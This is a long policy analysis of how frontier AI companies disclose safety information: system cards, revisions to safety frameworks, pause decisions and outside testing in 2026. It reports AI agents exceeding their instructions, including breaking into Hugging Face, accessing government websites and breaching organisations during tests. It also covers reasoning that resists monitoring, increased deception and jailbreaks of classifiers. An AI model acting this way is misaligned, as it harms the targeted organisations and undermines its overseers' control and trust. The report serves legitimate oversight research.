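These rows will soon be out of date. Three of the companies replaced their flagships in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. xAI had already moved to Grok 4.7 by 21 September, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). Some models also change without a new name. AI CERTS describes weekly updates to Grok 4.20, and one card cannot describe all of those versions. *Silent Updates* (2026) calls this problem the "post-deployment disclosure gap".

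### From a test result to a decision

A card can be published on time and still be of little use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, lists faults in chemical and biological tests. Some developers claim that a model scores "above human average" without defining which humans, and some give no human comparison at all. Others report results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which understates how dangerous it would be once someone found a jailbreak.

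A good general test, from Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, is whether an outside reader can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to an account of the remaining risk. If a step is missing, even a candid and detailed card gives the reader the company's judgement and only part of the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is detailed enough for a reader to follow each step in how the company classified the model's chemical and biological weapons risk and chose safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, from help with new ones, CB-2. In its tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore classed Opus 5.5 as CB-1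 and applied the biological safeguards it already used on Fable 5.

The definition of the threshold is the weakest part of the disclosure. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had earlier changed the CB-2 test from whether a model could significantly help attackers to whether it could replace scarce human experts, which is harder for a model to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. If thezvi is right, someone who read only the card would not have known that the standard had changed.

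Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports some results that reflect badly on the model. With the usual production safeguards off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tasks at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The opening summary of Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), omits these results and leads on safety with the best scores yet in Anthropic's automated alignment tests. Analysts should grade Anthropic's disclosure on the system card and treat the announcement as marketing.

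OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers an unusually wide range of topics, from mental health and hallucinations to whether the model fakes good behaviour during tests. It includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In its summary, OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also admits that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. This is a weakness because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to catch it planning something it shouldn't.

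xAI's recent cards cover more dangers than the company's reputation suggests. The xAI card for Grok 4.6 has tests of cyberattack skills, biological knowledge, jailbreaks and mental health, and xAI ran them on the final version of the model unless it noted otherwise. This avoids a common doubt about whether the tested model is the one on sale. But the stated primary purpose of the card is to show what Grok 4.6 can do and where it is most useful. The Grok 4.20 card from April began with the model's safety profile.

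After the Gemini 3 release, thezvi complained that Google did not name its outside testers, so nobody could ask them whether Google had summarised their findings fairly. Anthropic named two of its outside testers for Opus 5.5 on release day.

### Meta and the open-weight developers

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar complaints. For Muse Spark in 2026, Meta wrote a Safety & Preparedness Report substantial enough for Samadi to study alongside the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

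Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai usually publish their open models with a card written for the engineers who will run them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the number of safety-related words in such cards depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is. Meta and Google use these words more densely than Alibaba's Qwen team does. Many of the safety sections give generic warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the conditions in which safeguards fail.

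The Future of Life Institute found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Both still earned a D for information sharing in July 2026.

Open weights make up for some of what a model card leaves out, but not for Alibaba's best product, Qwen4-Max. TecAdmin lists the model, released on 16 November, as available only through Alibaba's own service, without downloadable weights.

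### Studies that grade the documents

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed the documentation for five frontier models and 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. They then built a pipeline to score the documentation of 50 models, giving 25% of the marks to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most other developers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most marks for missing information about deception, hallucinations and child safety.

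That result puts xAI level with Anthropic and contradicts the Transparency Index, where xAI tied for last. Timing explains some of the difference, since the index covered early 2025 and the Atlas included Grok 4.1, from November 2025. The two also measure different things, and the Transparency Index gives a third of its marks to training data and other inputs. The Atlas pipeline, which costs six cents a model, is also better at detecting whether a card has a section on deception than at judging the quality of the test described there. xAI's score is therefore good evidence that its cards cover the expected subjects, but much weaker evidence that they cover them well.

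*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a July 2026 audit of 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and child sexual abuse material. xAI's Grok Imagine and Midjourney had no public card. The audit covered only documents, so a company with no card may still have safeguards.

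### Behaviour specifications and system prompts

A behaviour specification describes how a company wants its model to behave, for instance when a user asks for medical advice or two instructions conflict. A system prompt is text, normally hidden from users, that a company places before every conversation in its own app. With these documents, an outsider can tell whether a strange answer is a fault or what the company intended.

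OpenAI published the first version of its specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution, and has also published the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. The Future of Life Institute has separate indicators for specifications and system prompts, and describes Anthropic, which publishes both, as the industry leader.

xAI is the main exception to the pattern. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication came after an embarrassment, but it gave the public something many competitors kept private. A published prompt has limits as evidence, though. Businesses that build on a model write their own prompts, and most of a model's behaviour comes from its training.

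### Where the measure misleads

A company that discloses weaknesses can look less safe than one that doesn't. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), published in eWeek the day after the model's release, explained why the model was so controversial. The main evidence was OpenAI's own disclosure that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anyone counting admitted weaknesses should therefore first check whether each company ran the relevant test, and should not treat a missing result as a pass.

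Length is an equally poor guide to how useful a safety document is. Long system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI partly reflect how many tests the companies run, but also how many capabilities their models have and how many staff they can spare to write. A short report that gives the test questions, a human comparison and the results with safeguards off would be more useful than a fifty-page report without them.

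Counting from the release date also misses the period when a company is already using a model internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. They want developers to report what models used internally do, how long they run unsupervised and who can use them. OpenAI now has a short section on internal use in the Astra card.

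The law is starting to require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how each model has been used. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what developers must tell the public about internal use. A system card is also weaker evidence of a company's motives when the law requires disclosure. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so companies' behavior in 2025, when they were freer to choose, is a better test of whether a mission leads them to publish. That year OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all released important models with a late system card or none.

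## Whether safety promises are kept, weakened or dropped

A company writes its own safety framework and can later change the promises in it. To check them, a reader has to compare the current text with earlier versions and with what the company did when it developed a dangerous model.

### Companies that never published a framework

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework. Twenty have signed, but METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists only twelve that had published one by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version for *Silent Revision* (2026).

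The eight signatories without a published framework are Mistral, Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI), IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the nine companies compared here, Mistral and Z.ai broke an explicit promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have no framework, but never promised one. xAI posted a draft on 10 February 2025, just in time, and took another six months to finish it.

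Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul AI summit. They were the first three companies to publish one, and no international agreement yet required them to. This is some of the best evidence that a safety mission affects conduct, although all three have since rewritten their frameworks.

### How to compare two versions

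To see whether a promise has changed, a reader first needs both the old and new files, because companies sometimes replace a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files replaced this way. In March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from version 1.1 of its framework and kept the same version number, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones.

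The next step is to list every commitment in the older version. Zhu counts any sentence in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The reader then looks for the matching passage in the newer version and marks the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed. Zhu also labels commitments as new or relocated, with relocated meaning that they now appear only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations.

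A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what happens after a bad test result. Rewording alone does not count. Zhu marks a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, which tilts the totals towards weakening.

Finally, the reader checks whether someone could learn from the company's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Microsoft once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and later changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu classed the change as partially announced because no one could tell from that wording that the reviews had become less frequent.

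### What the comparison found

Only seven of the twelve companies had published two or more versions. Zhu traced twelve of their nineteen revisions and coded 710 commitments. The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. They also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, that share falls to just under half of all material changes.

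The companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. In those eight, they did not mention 30% of the material changes at all, and for another 34% they named the general area but not the specific change or its direction. A reader therefore could not have identified 64% of the material changes from the companies' accounts. Companies were less likely to clearly announce a weakened commitment than a strengthened one, but they left the two unmentioned at about the same rate. They seem to have described weakened commitments vaguely more often than they omitted them, and Zhu makes no claim about their motives.

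Claude, Anthropic's model, did the initial coding, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other human coded the documents independently. This raises a concern about bias because Anthropic is one of the companies studied, but the results show little sign of favouritism, since Anthropic has one of the highest shares of weakened commitments.

The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is more reliable than the finding about whether companies announced them. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had become weaker or stronger, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies never mentioned fell from 53% to 30%, while the share that weakened a commitment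 fell only from 77% to 75%.

### Results by company

The table combines each company's traced revisions. Its last column gives the share of material changes, including additions, that the company did not clearly announce.

| Company | Revisions traced | Existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated, out of those materially changed | New commitments | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
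| Anthropic | 2 | 103 of 117 (88%) | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 of 39 (59%) | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 57 | 67% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 of 66 (65%) | 22 | No account published |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 | 71% |

The safety-branded companies do worse than the others on this measure. Under the standard grouping, 83% of their material changes to existing commitments weakened those commitments, compared with 60% at Meta and xAI. The narrow and wide groupings do not reverse the result.

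Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have loosened their safety frameworks more than Meta and xAI have, but they had more to loosen because their frameworks were more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's graders still ranked the three companies' frameworks above those of Meta and xAI in July 2026, after nearly all of these revisions.

Anthropic is also the only company in the study that publishes marked-up copies showing every deletion and insertion. It did so for five of the eight revisions on Zhu's list. Zhu left these five out of the main count because all their changes were visible, so the table omits Anthropic's most open revisions. As a check, Zhu traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of them weakenings. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, but someone who read only Anthropic's written summaries could not have identified two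 of them.

Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Only nine of version 2.2's 69 commitments survived without a material change. Anthropic explained the most important changes at length, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its December 2025 framework had a numerical limit for releasing a system, which had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk. A limit of one half was lenient, but an outsider could at least compare it with a test score.

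The law has not yet made much difference to how openly companies change their safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to its safety framework, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog. Zhu points out that a company can satisfy both without listing the individual commitments it changed. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show a trend.

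### How four companies loosened their pause commitments

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not ready. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the panel calling this "moving the goalposts", and notes that several panel members are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The companies' safety frameworks mostly support the panel's conclusion, though the changes differed between companies.

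Anthropic has weakened its pause commitment in two stages. In 2023 it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and did not mention the difference in its changelog. The revised policy still required Anthropic to pause training in some cases, for example if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that requirement too. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

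In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It announced the change in its changelog. OpenAI kept a stricter rule for models at Critical, the framework's highest danger level. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

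Google DeepMind never had as plain a promise to stop. Its framework sets out when a model's risk is acceptable enough to proceed. In September 2025 the company allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. It also made one threshold vaguer, though its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". The old threshold defined dangerous acceleration of AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the 2020–2024 rate. The new one refers to acceleration from "historical rates".

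Meta's changelog shows that in April 2026 it changed its rule for models at the high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The older text also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, so Meta may always have expected to release such a model after doing so. The newer text requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. The change partly weakens the rule and partly states more clearly what Meta would have done anyway.

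Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. If each company waits for the others to be careful, all three can weaken their safeguards while still following their frameworks.

### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic defends the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company would be better off if everyone slowed down but loses by slowing down alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out the argument. Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. If it stopped to build safeguards and its competitors did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.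 It also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse but moved more demanding security standards into the recommendations. In exchange, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that develops better safeguards at a similar cost.

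Williams and Freund object that a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments to act, while admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They add that many companies copied Anthropic's framework and may now copy its retreat. If the problem really requires collective action, they argue, Anthropic ought to be campaigning harder for regulation. They also say it could have kept promises that would not have slowed it down much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

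They still came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. The old policy already had an escape clause, which by the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

The collective-action argument is a reasonable defence for dropping an open-ended promise to stop even if competitors continued. It does much less to explain why Anthropic did not add the less demanding promises, which would have lost it little ground to competitors. It also does not excuse the way Anthropic presented the earlier policy. Williams and Freund note that many readers took the pause commitment to be binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

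### What companies held back in 2026

The second half of 2026 gave outsiders a chance to compare the written commitments with decisions that cost the companies something.

| When | Company | What it held back | Likeliest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra | Written threshold |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training, for two weeks | Incident and written threshold |
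| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Incident |
| By mid-September | Meta | Launch of its Muse model | Unclear |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | New internal standard |

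The best example of a written commitment working is OpenAI's decision of 7 August. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, paused some of the work and slowed down the model. This was a milder step than halting development, but OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it did and described stronger safeguards. The release began two days later. OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards meet its Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed the rule or only came close.

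*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework by 18 August. A comparison of the old and new versions should start with whether the words "halt further development" have been kept, changed or removed.

Incidents had more to do with the other decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also published on 18 August, attributes the company's new measures to Astra's possible Critical rating and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that day that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the September pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing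 government websites without authorisation.

Anthropic's August pause probably belongs with these. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, the company reported that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Version 3.0 of its policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, so it is hard to see which written threshold could have required the pause.

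OpenAI went further than its framework required when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The framework in force had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for a model that disregards its instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, describes new requirements, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

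Meta's delay is harder to classify. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta's framework could have required the delay, but his general reference to these concerns does not show whether a model had reached a threshold.

Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table that a company said was unrelated to an incident. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei called six weeks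 a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic's decision to slow down alone for six weeks is hard to reconcile with its argument for version 3.0, made nine months earlier, that slowing down alone would be self-defeating. However, six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training by then. Outsiders also cannot check when pretraining would otherwise have started. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the short term, but adds that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

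These decisions do not clearly reflect a safety mission. OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the seven, but most of theirs followed failures of their own systems, and a company with no publicised incident had less reason to stop. The pauses were still real sacrifices. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic gave the same problem as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

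Neither company has firmly promised to pause again. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore start its next model on schedule, with weaker safeguards than it wanted this time, without breaking a promise.

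## How thoroughly models are tested before release, and by whom

A company can keep the promises in its safety framework only if its tests find the dangers the framework describes. An analyst can compare companies by which dangers they test for, how hard testers push a model to show what it can do, whether they run controlled trials with people, which outsiders get access and on what terms, and whether a bad result has ever changed a release.

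The evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades covers most of these questions for one flagship model from each of the nine companies. Newer models have since replaced most of these flagships, but the same questions applied to every company.

### What the companies tested for

The Institute's evidence covers five dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, automation of AI research, scheming, and manipulation of people.

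| Company and model | Dangers tested | Outside testers before release | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | All five | UK AISI | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | All but manipulation | UK AISI, the US testing centre, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks |
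| Meta, Muse Spark | All but manipulation | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | All but AI research, some thinly | None named | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | – |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | – |

The same entry can stand for very different amounts of work. For biological risk, OpenAI ran seven kinds of internal test and compared GPT-5.5 with human experts on several of them. One test, on fixing faulty laboratory procedures, used the scores of 12 scientists with PhDs as the baseline. Anthropic relied more on expert judgement. Nine biologists and two chemists probed Opus 4.7 and found it strong at combining published work but weak when a task needed a new approach. xAI mostly used sets of questions. Z.ai published a cybersecurity score, 43.2% on a test of finding flaws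 in real software, but presented it as a measure of the model's skill, not its risk.

A model that refuses a question or gets only one attempt will look less dangerous than it is, so testers have to draw out its capabilities. They can give it more time and more attempts, connect it to tools, or use a version trained without refusals. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all tested versions without refusals or safeguards, and OpenAI gave outside testers a version that refused less. Meta allowed up to 30 attempts at each hacking challenge in one set, which is realistic because attackers can also try again. Google DeepMind ran its cyber tests with and without Gemini 3.1 Pro's extended-reasoning mode. The model did significantly worse with the mode on, so testing only the mode expected to be stronger would have underestimated it.

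Some tests have become too easy to be informative. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of single attempts on a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic acknowledged that its latest models were close to the maximum score on such tests.

### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. One group attempts a task with the model, and a comparison group attempts the same task without it, usually using only the internet. These trials provide the most direct evidence on misuse, because a model can score well on written questions and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory.

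None of the nine companies ran such a trial on the flagship model the Institute assessed. Anthropic had run two on the earlier Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI has not reported a randomised uplift trial since the system card for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models in a laboratory trial with novices, which Panoplia Laboratories ran and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund.

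Google DeepMind ran a controlled study with people on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it covered manipulation, not biology. The model raised the odds of changing a person's belief by up to 3.6 times compared with a non-AI baseline. Gemini 3 Pro had produced the same figure, and Google DeepMind judged the result to be below its alert threshold. The lack of such studies in biology is more serious, because companies rely on written tests in that field to decide whether a model could help with a weapon.

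### Why the graders put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic

Anthropic leads all of the Institute's six domains except risk assessment, where OpenAI is ahead. The lead is small, since both companies and Google DeepMind have a C+. The Institute attributes it to OpenAI's broader set of tests and more varied outside testers, and two reviewers said OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks.

OpenAI tested for one fewer of the Institute's five categories of danger than Anthropic. Its testing was broad because of the number of tests in each category and its use of five outside testing organisations, compared with one for Anthropic. OpenAI also gave detailed survey answers about how long outsiders had access, what it paid them and what they could publish, while Anthropic's entries on payment and timing are "not specified". Part of OpenAI's lead therefore reflects its fuller answers about testing arrangements.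 One reviewer credited Anthropic with stronger tests of AI research, scheming and misalignment.

The Institute's focus on a single model also works against Anthropic. One reviewer's description of the company as having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" is fair for the release of Opus 4.7, but METR's *Featured Research* lists four projects on Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026, three of them reviews of its risk reports. In the fourth, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. These projects covered the company's own reasoning about risk, which most testing before a release does not.

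METR's reviews were mixed. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) thought the evidence was generally presented clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. A company that invites this kind of criticism and lets others read it is doing more than one that only buys tests of its models.

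### Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Meta had more outside testers than any other company in the table, though some of them also advised it on which threats to consider. Scale AI, which tested whether Muse Spark resisted harmful requests, is not independent of Meta, which bought 49% of it in 2025. Meta did not specify its financial ties to testers in the Institute's evidence.

xAI named no outside testers for Grok 4.1. METR does list xAI among the companies that have given it access, so xAI has had some contact with outside evaluators. Its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report faults, covers ordinary security flaws and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, offered up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the board, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one on biological risks.

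Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The Institute found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. The security assessments that Chinese law requires may include tests the public cannot see, but that would not explain the lack of reported testing at Mistral, which is French. The Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks. A draft Shanghai standard lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the high-risk capabilities, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks.

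The US testing centre could test DeepSeek's models without an invitation because the company publishes their weights. In September 2025 the centre reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The centre belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies doing well, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable. Even so, outsiders can learn more about misuse from this result than from anything DeepSeek reported for V4.

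The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Whether a bad result changes a release

Companies usually respond to bad test results by adding safeguards and then releasing the model. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. It rated the model high-risk, added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, but released the model after deciding that it fell short of the more serious level. Anthropic experimented with ways to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training.

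xAI released Grok 4.1 although its own tests showed more deception and manipulation than before. The Institute's graders complained that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

Outside testing has also mostly led to changes in safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen requests. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

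OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in internal tests, the clearest case of a company stopping a release over its own findings. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Outside testers can still depend financially on the developers whose models they assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It told the Institute that payment never depends on the result, and that it has no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government testers. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and says it checks their independence first.

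Control over publication may matter more than payment. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish pre-release test results, though they can test the public model afterwards and publish freely. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own high-level summary of what testers found. Anthropic lets evaluators publish only after it has reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

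METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It accepts free access and computing credits from the companies. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for continued access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most access of this kind depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and which findings are published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from industry. They also propose four levels of assurance. They regard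 the first as the peak of current practice and recommend that the leading companies reach the second soon, which would require more private information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible.

Several of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But their description of current practice matches what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the Institute. An Illinois law will require an annual outside audit from 2028, which goes some way towards the proposal. Developers may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the outcome.

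### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, in which Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see much more than testers who get a finished model for two or three weeks, because they could follow a model from training to internal use and would depend less on the company's choice of what to show them and when.

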